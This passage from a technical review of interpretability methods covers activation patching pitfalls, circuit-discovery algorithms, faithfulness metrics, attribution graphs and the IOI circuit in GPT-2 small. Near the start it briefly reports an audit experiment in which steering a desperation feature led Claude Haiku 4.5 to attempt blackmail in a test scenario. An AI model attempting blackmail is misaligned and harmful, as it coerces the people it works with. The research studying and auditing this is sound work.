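In this deliberately difficult test, predictions based on the passages on an ordinary feature page were barely better than guessing. Predictions improved with the later features but remained poor, and the test included only ten groups. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

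The researchers also examined several features related to desperation, using the blackmail scenario described in the section on lenses. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the rest seemed to concern talking about it. Strengthening that feature led Claude Haiku 4.5 to attempt blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. An auditor who picked a feature by its label could easily have chosen one of the others and concluded that desperation did not contribute to the blackmail.

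### When a patch works through an idle pathway

A successful intervention can also mislead. Researchers sometimes find a direction by training instead of averaging. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, adjusts a direction until patching along it makes the model give the answer that fits the other prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can work through a pathway that is normally inactive.

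Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and it calculates its output as follows:

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 3 does all the work. Unit 1 varies with the input, but the output ignores it. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always 0. Now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along a direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, (0.71, 0.71, 0):

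- The difference between the two states is (5, 0, 5) − (1, 0, 1) = (4, 0, 4).
- The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
- The patched state is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).
- The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The result is the same as if the experimenter had patched unit 3. The variation in unit 1 has switched on unit 2, which is never active in normal use.

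Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts that differed only in which name came first. They patched the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP block at the last token, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task. Some directions in these units don't affect the block's output, because its second matrix discards them.

| Patched part of the MLP block | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
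|---|---|---|
| All hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction trained with DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its discarded part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The discarded part alone | 0% | 0.0% |

Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the original answer, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that could have no effect by itself, as with unit 1. A direction trained on the residual stream kept most of its effect when the corresponding part was removed (127.5%, down from 140.7%). After further experiments, Makelov and colleagues considered this direction faithful to the model's computation. They also argue that idle pathways could explain why editing a model's weights can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it.

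In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real activations normally vary in directions that later layers discard, so a correct direction can have a discarded part too. They show this with unit 3 of the toy network. Removing its discarded part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that everyone agrees is right.

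This counterexample works only if the vector is left at its reduced length. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching along a direction, it gives 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The trained direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, whereas they report about 85% in their own work on another task. They interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often perform the same function, and that three with an effect of this size would together flip the answer. The dispute over the word doesn't affect the comparison in the table's first two rows, which shows that the whole block doesn't transmit the direction's effect between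 these prompts.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turned that comparison into a general test. When a researcher splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. On film reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction in the final state moved the answer 3.0 times as far as patching the entire state, so patching the remainder must have about −2.0 times the effect of patching the entire state.

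Across six small models, patching DAS directions had significantly larger effects than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching the directions changed the output, but patching the whole state did not significantly push the output the same way, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. DAS directions are usually trained to make the effect as large as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions in the final state to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the directions' effects were typically within 3% of that target.

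Their test measures only the size of an effect. The misleading direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). Such an excess makes the size of the effect poor evidence for a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction is wrong.

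Steering with averages can also activate pathways that are inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues constructed a network with a unit that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 on every natural example of two classes, A and B. Adding the difference of class means to one B example produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. The network then answers "A" only because of this unit, which plays no part in recognising real examples of A.

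### Controls to look for

A reader can judge an intervention by the comparisons that accompany it.

- Random directions or components of equal size. A steering vector should have more effect than random vectors of the same length, and an ablation more than removing equally many random components. Random vectors are a weak baseline, since later layers may hardly respond to them. A difference of means calculated with shuffled labels is harder to beat. For patching, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also copying in unrelated states.
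- A sweep of strengths. With the California feature from the section on toolkits, Makou and colleagues tried strengths of 150, 420 and 2,000 on four unrelated prompts. At 420, two of the answers they show contained broken or repeated word fragments. At 2,000, all four collapsed into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". A result at a single strength could come from anywhere on this range.
- A check for general damage. In the first example of this section, the corrupt logit difference was −3.3. A patch that destroyed the model's ability to tell the names apart would bring it to 0, for a recovered fraction of 3.3 ÷ 6.8, or 0.49. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at each name's score separately. For steering, researchers should also measure fluency and performance on unrelated tasks.
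- The effect of patching the whole state at the same place, for any direction that someone has trained.
- New prompts and contexts. Grant and colleagues show that a patch can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so a test on one template may miss its side effects.

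## Finding and testing circuits

The experiments in the last section patch or ablate one part of a model at a time. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour, such as completing the IOI prompt with "Mary". To find one, researchers work out which of a model's thousands of connections matter, then test whether those connections are enough to produce the behaviour.

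### The cost of patching every connection

Each part of a transformer reads the sum of what earlier parts have written to the residual stream, so it has a direct connection, or edge, from every earlier part. Patching an edge replaces one term in that sum for only one later part.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number is large because each attention head has three separate inputs, for its query, key and value. In the last layer, the 12 heads have 36 inputs, and each input reads from 144 earlier outputs, which makes 5,184 edges. Patching each edge separately on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take about 32 million runs. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes longer.

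### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all these effects together with edge attribution patching (EAP). Suppose a sender u outputs z_u on the clean prompt and z′_u on the corrupt one. Patching the edge from u to a receiver v changes v's input by z′_u − z_u. If M is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, the effect of a small change is roughly the change multiplied by the slope of M at that point:

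M(patched) − M(clean) ≈ (z′_u − z_u) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

The last term is the gradient, which has one slope for each coordinate of v's input. For example, if z′_u − z_u is (−2.0, 1.0) and the gradient is (0.4, 0.1), the score is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7, so EAP predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.8.

The method is fast because it scores every edge using the same three passes through the model. One clean run and one corrupt run give the difference for every sender, and one backward pass (a calculation also used to train models) gives the gradient for every receiver. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign so as not to lose edges that work against the right answer.

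EAP's estimates can be poor for individual edges. On a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores matched the true patching effects only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP was better than an older, slower search at recovering circuits that people had found by hand, which suggests that it can select many of the right edges without measuring their effects accurately.

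### Integrated gradients

EAP fails when small changes to an activation on the clean prompt don't affect M but larger ones do. Suppose M rises by 1 as an activation a goes from 0 to 1, then stays level, and that a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one. Patching lowers M by 1, but the slope at a = 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

Hanna and colleagues reduce this error with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They blend the token vectors of the two prompts in m steps, from nearly corrupt to fully clean, and average the gradients:

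score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂M/∂(input of v) at corrupt + (k/m)(clean − corrupt)

With five steps, the example has gradients of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 at a = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. Their average is 0.2, so the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. More steps would bring it closer to the true value of −1. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so the method should in theory take about five times as long as EAP.

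They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the connection from the token vectors to the first MLP block. But on IOI, circuits from both methods reproduced only about 60% of the logit difference, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 80%. EAP-IG was mainly better at ranking the few most important edges, and didn't consistently estimate patching effects more accurately than EAP across all edges.

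*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) identifies another weakness of EAP-IG, which gives every step equal weight even if the activation changes much more in some steps than in others. Suppose an activation changes by 0.2 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 2.8 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in its own step and adds the results, which gives 0.2. In repeated searches on new samples of prompts, CEAP's circuits were at least as consistent as EAP-IG's and often more so.

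### Greedy pruning, learned masks and decomposition

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) uses real patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with the whole model and work backwards from the output.
2. Replace one edge's activation with its value from the corrupt prompt.
3. Measure how much further the output moves from the intact model's output, using the KL divergence.
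4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently.
5. Continue until every remaining edge has had its turn.

On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The search runs the model again for each edge, and the order of testing can affect the result. For example, if either of two heads can perform the same function, ACDC may remove the one it tests first and keep the other.

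Another approach is to learn which edges to keep. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) assigns each edge an adjustable number, called a mask, that controls how much of its signal gets through. Training removes as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the original. The researchers applied this to CodeLlama-13B, about 100 times the size of the models that automated searches usually handle. Some mask methods, including one in CircuitKIT, don't need corrupt prompts.

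Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen component and a part from everything else, then calculates how each later operation changes both parts. The size of the chosen component's part at the output is its contribution. The method doesn't need corrupt prompts or gradients. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adapted it to transformers and reported that ACDC often took hours to find a circuit and recovered known circuits no better than contextual decomposition did. The split is only approximate in some operations, such as the gated MLP blocks of newer models.

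### Faithfulness and the six diagnostics

The usual score for a finished circuit is its normalised faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupt) ÷ (clean − corrupt)

"Clean" and "corrupt" are the intact model's results on the two prompts, and "circuit" is the result on the clean prompt when only the circuit works normally. If the logit differences are 3.5 (clean), −3.3 (corrupt) and 2.8 (circuit), the faithfulness is (2.8 + 3.3) ÷ (3.5 + 3.3), or about 0.90. This is the same formula as for the recovered fraction in the last section, but here the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit instead of restoring a single activation.

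CircuitKIT reports this score alongside several others. Seth and colleagues describe six diagnostics:

| Diagnostic | What the software does | What a good circuit achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patching | gives edges outside the circuit their values from the corrupt prompt | faithfulness near 1 |
| Ablation | replaces components outside the circuit with zeros or averages | faithfulness near 1 |
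| Stability | repeats the search on new samples of prompts | large overlap and similar rankings |
| Robustness | repeats the patching test with paraphrases, added sentences or other swaps | a score close to the original |
| Baselines | compares the circuit with others of equal size, chosen at random or by the size of their weights | a clearly higher score |
| Generalisation | tests the circuit on a related task, such as IOI with two sentences | a similar score on both tasks |

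For stability, the overlap is the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 10 components each and share 8, together they contain 12 distinct components, so the overlap is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67.

Measuring the overlap between two circuits can't replace testing whether each works on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds". The overlap between their components was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

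Faithfulness scores can also be negative. Seth and colleagues searched for a circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. Under causal patching, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros, the score was −2.61, meaning the remaining model favoured refusal even less than the intact model did on harmless requests. Software that limits scores to the range from 0 to 1 would have reported this score as 0.

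### How the ablation defines the circuit

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2 small, keeping the circuit the same but changing the ablation method. Wang and colleagues had replaced components outside the circuit with averages, at particular token positions, and recovered 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole components, the median recovery was well over 100%. Using activations from individual prompts instead of averages tended to lower the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave results below 0%.

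Faithfulness also varied widely between prompts, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few. Wu and colleagues, who studied the same kind of outlier, consider it largely harmless. The formula divides by the intact model's difference between the two prompts, so if that difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the faithfulness is 10,000%. Averaging such percentages can be misleading, so the prompts need a check for very small denominators.

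A more basic problem is that the choice of ablation partly determines which circuit is right. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer built from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same in the clean and corrupt prompts. Patching this edge with a corrupt activation therefore changes nothing, and the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, which destroys the position information, so under that method the edge does belong.

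Conmy and colleagues graded three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms searched with corrupt activations. None fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to ablate edges, as the third, ACDC, already did, and graded all three against the circuit for corrupt activations. All three achieved perfect scores.

Seth and colleagues cite this work as evidence that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. In the experiment on the tiny transformer, however, the differences between the algorithms disappeared rather than reversed, which supports a narrower claim. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a ranking from one reference circuit.

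Two studies that differ in several ways rank EAP-IG and ACDC in opposite orders. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits of equal size in models with more than 160 million parameters. EAP-IG's circuits kept 2–15% of the intact model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. Seth and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 small, which the next section describes, ranks EAP-IG well above ACDC. They attribute ACDC's low score to requiring every method to keep the same number of components, which ACDC isn't designed to do.

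Miller and colleagues recommend choosing an ablation that fits the question. Researchers should replace activations with zeros if they want to include the parts that work out that a name should come next, and with averages if they want only the parts that choose between the names, because averages preserve whatever the prompts have in common.

### CircuitKIT on six model families

In July 2026, Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, a year-completion task, in six models from different families. Each search used 256 examples and kept about 70% of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks. They replaced activations with zeros in the ablation test and averaged circuit overlap over three samples of prompts.

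| Model | Patching: IOI | Patching: Greater-Than | Ablation: IOI | Ablation: Greater-Than | Overlap: IOI | Overlap: Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.919 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.978 | 0.542 | 0.805 | 0.896 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.346 | 0.654 | 0.833 | 0.801 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.951 | 0.244 | 0.858 | 0.812 | 0.874 |
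| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.799 | 0.961 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| Phi-2 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 | 0.879 | 0.891 |

On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, patching recovered all of the behaviour and zero ablation only 24%. Both results can be correct because the tests remove different things. The corrupt prompt is still an English sentence about people in a shop, so its activations carry information about the grammar, the token positions and the fact that a name should come next. Under patching, the circuit only has to supply whatever depends on the names. Zero ablation also removes the information the two prompts share, which parts of the circuit may need.

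For example, suppose a component in the circuit adds its two inputs, subtracts 4 and applies ReLU. One input is a signal that is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupt one. The other is a background of 5 on both prompts, supplied by a component outside the circuit. The output is therefore 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one. Patching the outside component with its value from the corrupt prompt leaves the background at 5, so the output on the clean prompt stays at 2 and the faithfulness is 1. Setting the background to zero instead gives ReLU(−3) = 0, so the faithfulness is 0.

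Seth and colleagues attribute the range of ablation scores to the choice of replacement value. That choice could explain Gemma's low score, but this isn't proven. Repeating the test with averages as the replacement values would help to check. Gemma's Greater-Than circuit scored 0.858, so the low score doesn't apply to all of the model's circuits.

The patching scores are also less impressive than they look, because a circuit that keeps 70% of the components leaves little to replace. Every circuit scored higher than random circuits of the same size, but Gemma's IOI circuit scored only 1.2 times as high. The largest meaningful ratio was 7.2, for Llama on IOI. Seven of the twelve cases had no meaningful ratio because the random circuits scored zero or less.

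The overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 need a similar adjustment. Two random selections of 70% of the components would share 49% of all components and together cover 91%, giving an overlap of about 0.54. The observed values are clearly higher, but an overlap of 0.80 would be much stronger evidence if the circuits kept only 2% of the model.

Drawing new samples from the same dataset also doesn't test whether a circuit depends on how the prompts are worded. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts formed two groups by sentence template, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Different templates also produced different circuits on IOI and Greater-Than. Averaging over templates could therefore combine several circuits into one that doesn't describe how the model handles any particular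 wording. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores on GPT-2 small varied between inputs even with exact patching, so faster approximations aren't the only source of instability. Small differences in the average scores then produce different circuits when researchers apply a cut-off. The paper notes that its measure of stability treats all edges equally, so a core of important edges might still be stable.

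High faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a circuit is useful for modifying a model. Seth and colleagues used different methods to choose 30% of the components of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to remove, then measured the model's accuracy on yes/no questions. With EAP-IG, the model kept 57% of its original accuracy, compared with 52% for a random choice and 99% for a learned mask. With a standard pruning method that doesn't search for circuits, accuracy was 103% of the original. Across ten methods, higher patching faithfulness was correlated with worse accuracy after pruning (−0.78). These results come from one model and one dataset, but they are a good reason to test the modified model directly.

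### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of heads and MLP blocks shows where a computation takes place, but not what information passes between its parts. Anthropic researchers therefore developed attribution graphs, which trace a single prompt through features instead. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the prompt through the original model and store its attention weights and normalisation scales.
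2. Replace the MLP blocks with transcoders, whose features approximately reproduce what the blocks write.
3. Add an error node at each layer and token position, containing whatever the transcoders missed. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
4. Calculate the connections between the active features. Each one's strength is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight, which depends on the two features' directions and any stored attention weights between them.
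5. Remove the features and connections that have little direct or indirect influence on the predicted token.
6. Test the remaining account by changing features in the original model.

For the prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, suppose a "webs" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.9 to a "spider" feature, so it contributes 1.8. An "animal" feature contributes 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4, and error nodes contribute 0.3, so the total input to "spider" is 2.5. The contributions add up exactly because the attention weights and normalisation scales are fixed. Pruning might remove "animal" and leave a path from "webs" through "spider" to "8".

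The error nodes contribute 0.3, or 12% of the input, and the graph can't show what that part represents. If most of a prediction's support passes through error nodes, the readable paths may leave out the main computation. This is a reason to display the error nodes even though they have no labels.

Error nodes guarantee the right output, but a transcoder may still reach it by a different mechanism from the MLP block it replaces. In step 6, researchers might suppress "spider" in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. If the answer stays at 8, the graph may be missing another route, or later parts of the model may have compensated for the change.

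Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can also show that a head moved information from "webs" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "webs". HeadVis includes a method that helps explain why, by breaking down attention scores into pairs of features.

### Interference weights

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. Ideally, researchers could read connections directly from the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt. But in superposition, feature directions overlap, so two unrelated features may have a large weight between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding this problem was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

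In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP block with a transcoder. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get the direct weights between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens. These "virtual weights", about 331 million in total, all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions.

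For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". On the direct path from the current token to the output, the largest weight from "IN" favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the prediction worse. Other paths usually outweigh it, so the model can still give the right answer.

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights by effectiveness and helpfulness. A weight's effectiveness is how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. Its helpfulness is how much the model's prediction error, or loss, would rise without it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness put "E" second, after "T", which is a more common continuation.

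Large weights can be helpful or misleading. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text favoured parts of Chinese characters and were helpful, but those for a feature that responds to French word endings favoured Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved the Arabic-script weights down the list, although some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

Even weights that have an effect can mislead when read one at a time. One feature activates on line breaks in computer code. It relies on attention to detect the surrounding code, and negative direct weights stop it from activating strongly on other kinds of white space. Its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. Read alone, these weights suggest that the feature detects where in the text a token appears, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly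 cancel.

Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights from the whole model. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07, compared with a loss of roughly 3.3 at the end of training. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, or about the original number, seriously damaged performance.

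Better filtering probably won't solve this. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues think it would help more to find a different set of features that needs fewer connections for the same computation. Their transcoder was imperfect, and some of its features had several meanings. But the "utions" weight connects two tokens directly, so the transcoder can't have caused all the interference.

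For now, anyone reading a circuit from weights has to check which connections affect the output on real text. The most accurate checks need too much compute for large models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Methods that need less compute can use such patterns of co-activation to discount connections between unrelated features.

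Some researchers instead train models with most of their weights set to zero, so there are fewer connections to read. Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which the circuits were small and readable but could be unfaithful to the model's computation. Wu and colleagues tested this training and found no strong evidence that it makes a model use the same circuit for differently worded prompts.

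## One behaviour examined by several methods

Seth and colleagues describe the IOI task as the most replicated task in research on finding circuits. Many studies of the task use GPT-2 small, so readers can compare the results of different methods on the same model and behaviour.

### The published circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attributed this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

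| Class | Heads | Proposed function in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | at "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | at the second "John", attend to "went" and signal that "John" is a repeat |
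| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | at "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | at "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | at "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

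"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output using path patching, replacing activations with ones from sentences containing three unrelated names. The heads that directly affected the logits were the name movers and negative name movers. The heads that affected the name movers' queries were the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here "John"). The paper continued tracing in this way back to the early layers.

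The S-inhibition heads send two signals: which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts where one or both signals differed. The results roughly fit a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other name's position. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. With the original position and an unrelated name, the formula gives 2.31 and the experiment gave 2.45. With the other position and the original name, the formula gives −1.32 and the experiment gave −0.99. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

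If the model works by rejecting repeated names, as proposed, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%.

The circuit did less well on a test of completeness. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the logit differences. If the circuit contained everything the model uses, the two differences should stay close, and for most sets of heads they did. But a search for bad cases found sets that left them up to 3.09 apart, a large gap given that the model's normal logit difference is 3.56. The circuit must therefore be missing something, though these sets mixed heads from several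 classes and gave little idea of what. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was 0.46 away, so matching the model's score is poor evidence that a circuit is complete.

### The same heads in MURANO

In 2026, Makou and colleagues retested these heads with MURANO. They first replaced each head's output at the last token with its output from a corrupt prompt, one head at a time. The logit difference fell most when they replaced one of the three name movers and rose most when they replaced one of the two negative name movers. On its own, this result suggests that the model needs the name movers to answer correctly.

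Next, they measured how strongly the name movers attended from the last token to the right name. The averages were 0.812, 0.742 and 0.460. These figures suggest that the heads retrieve the name, but according to Wang and colleagues, the negative name movers, which lower the name's score, also attend strongly to it.

A third test examined what the heads write by passing each name token through a head's output weights and the unembedding, as if the head attended only to that token. The name ranked among the top five output tokens in 96% to 100% of cases, so the heads tend to copy names they attend to. But the test skips the attention step, so it doesn't show that a head copied "Mary" on any actual prompt.

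Makou and colleagues then changed only what the S-inhibition heads sent to the query of one name mover at a time. This lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between the clean and corrupt prompts for head 9.9 and by 22.8% for head 10.0, but raised it by 4.9% for head 9.6. Wang and colleagues had patched the queries of all three name movers together, which could have hidden an exception like head 9.6. Patching the name movers' values had no measurable effect, so the S-inhibition heads seem to influence where name movers attend, not what they copy.

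Finally, replacing the outputs of all three name movers with averages raised the logit difference from 3.484 to 3.520. This result alone would suggest that the heads are irrelevant. Wang and colleagues had also found only a small change, a 5% drop, in a similar test.

The first and last results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The patching test held all other attention heads at their clean values, while the ablation let them respond to the change. As an invented example, suppose the name movers contribute +4.0, the negative name movers −2.5 and everything else +2.0, for a total of 3.5. With the other heads frozen, losing the name movers would leave −0.5. If the other heads can respond, the negative name movers have less to suppress and might contribute only −0.5, while backup heads raise the contribution of everything else to +4.0. The total is again 3.5, which is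 an example of self-repair.

Wang and colleagues' data suggest that the model depends on the name movers and their backups as a group. In the isolated circuit, the logit difference was 2.11 without the three name movers and fell to 0.81 when the researchers also removed six of the backup heads one by one.

Together, the measurements indicate that the name movers normally attend to the right name, can copy it, and write information that favours it, and that the S-inhibition heads help direct at least two of them. However, the model can still answer correctly when all three name movers are ablated. Ablation alone would have shown only this last result, which patching alone would have missed.

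### Six algorithms on the same task

MURANO's tests started from heads that people had already identified. Seth and colleagues instead used CircuitKIT to run six search algorithms on IOI. They counted how many of each algorithm's 15 highest-scoring components were among 15 heads chosen from the published circuit. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that adapts the path between the two prompts to the model, and IBCircuit learns a mask over components.

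| Algorithm | Causal patching | Ablation | Published heads in top 15 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 (60%) | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 (60%) | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 (67%) | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 (13%) | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 (33%) | 63 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 (0%) | 25 |

Fifteen components chosen at random would include one or two of the published heads on average. The three edge-attribution methods clearly did better than that. ACDC did not, but the fixed circuit size put it at a disadvantage. Contextual decomposition found none of the published heads but did well on both faithfulness tests. EAP-GP found the most published heads but reproduced only 22% of the behaviour under ablation.

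However, the overlap column covers only the top 15 components, while the faithfulness tests used a much larger set. That set would be about 109 of the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks at the stated setting, though a printed summary of one GPT-2 run gives a circuit size of 46. Either way, the table doesn't show that contextual decomposition's top 15 components can do the task by themselves. The results also come from a single random seed.

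### How much the measuring units explain

Contextual decomposition's top 15 components consisted of all 12 MLP blocks and three attention heads. The published circuit contains only attention heads, so the largest possible overlap was three. Three heads chosen at random would miss all 15 published ones 72% of the time. An overlap of zero is therefore weak evidence that the heads the method ranks as important differ from those Wang and colleagues found.

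Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks out of the circuit because only attention moves information between tokens, but they kept every MLP block running in their tests. The "26-head circuit" they tested therefore included 12 MLP blocks that the published diagram doesn't show. Removing the first block reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing any other single block had little effect, but removing all the others together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

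*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* compares the method's results with manually identified circuits for IOI and two other tasks, ranking only attention heads. It reports an average AUC of 97%, so heads in the published circuits nearly always ranked above the others. The method was especially good at finding negative and backup heads.

The choice of units could explain most of the difference between 97% and zero, but the two studies also used different scores and code. Ranking CircuitKIT's scores for attention heads alone and calculating the AUC would show how much of the difference remains.

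The choice of units in a circuit also affects its measured faithfulness. If a circuit consists of selected edges, a researcher can keep only those edges or keep every outgoing edge of the components involved. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that keeping every outgoing edge raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Scores for a set of heads and a set of edges are therefore not comparable, even on the same task.

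### Whether the published circuit is a fair standard

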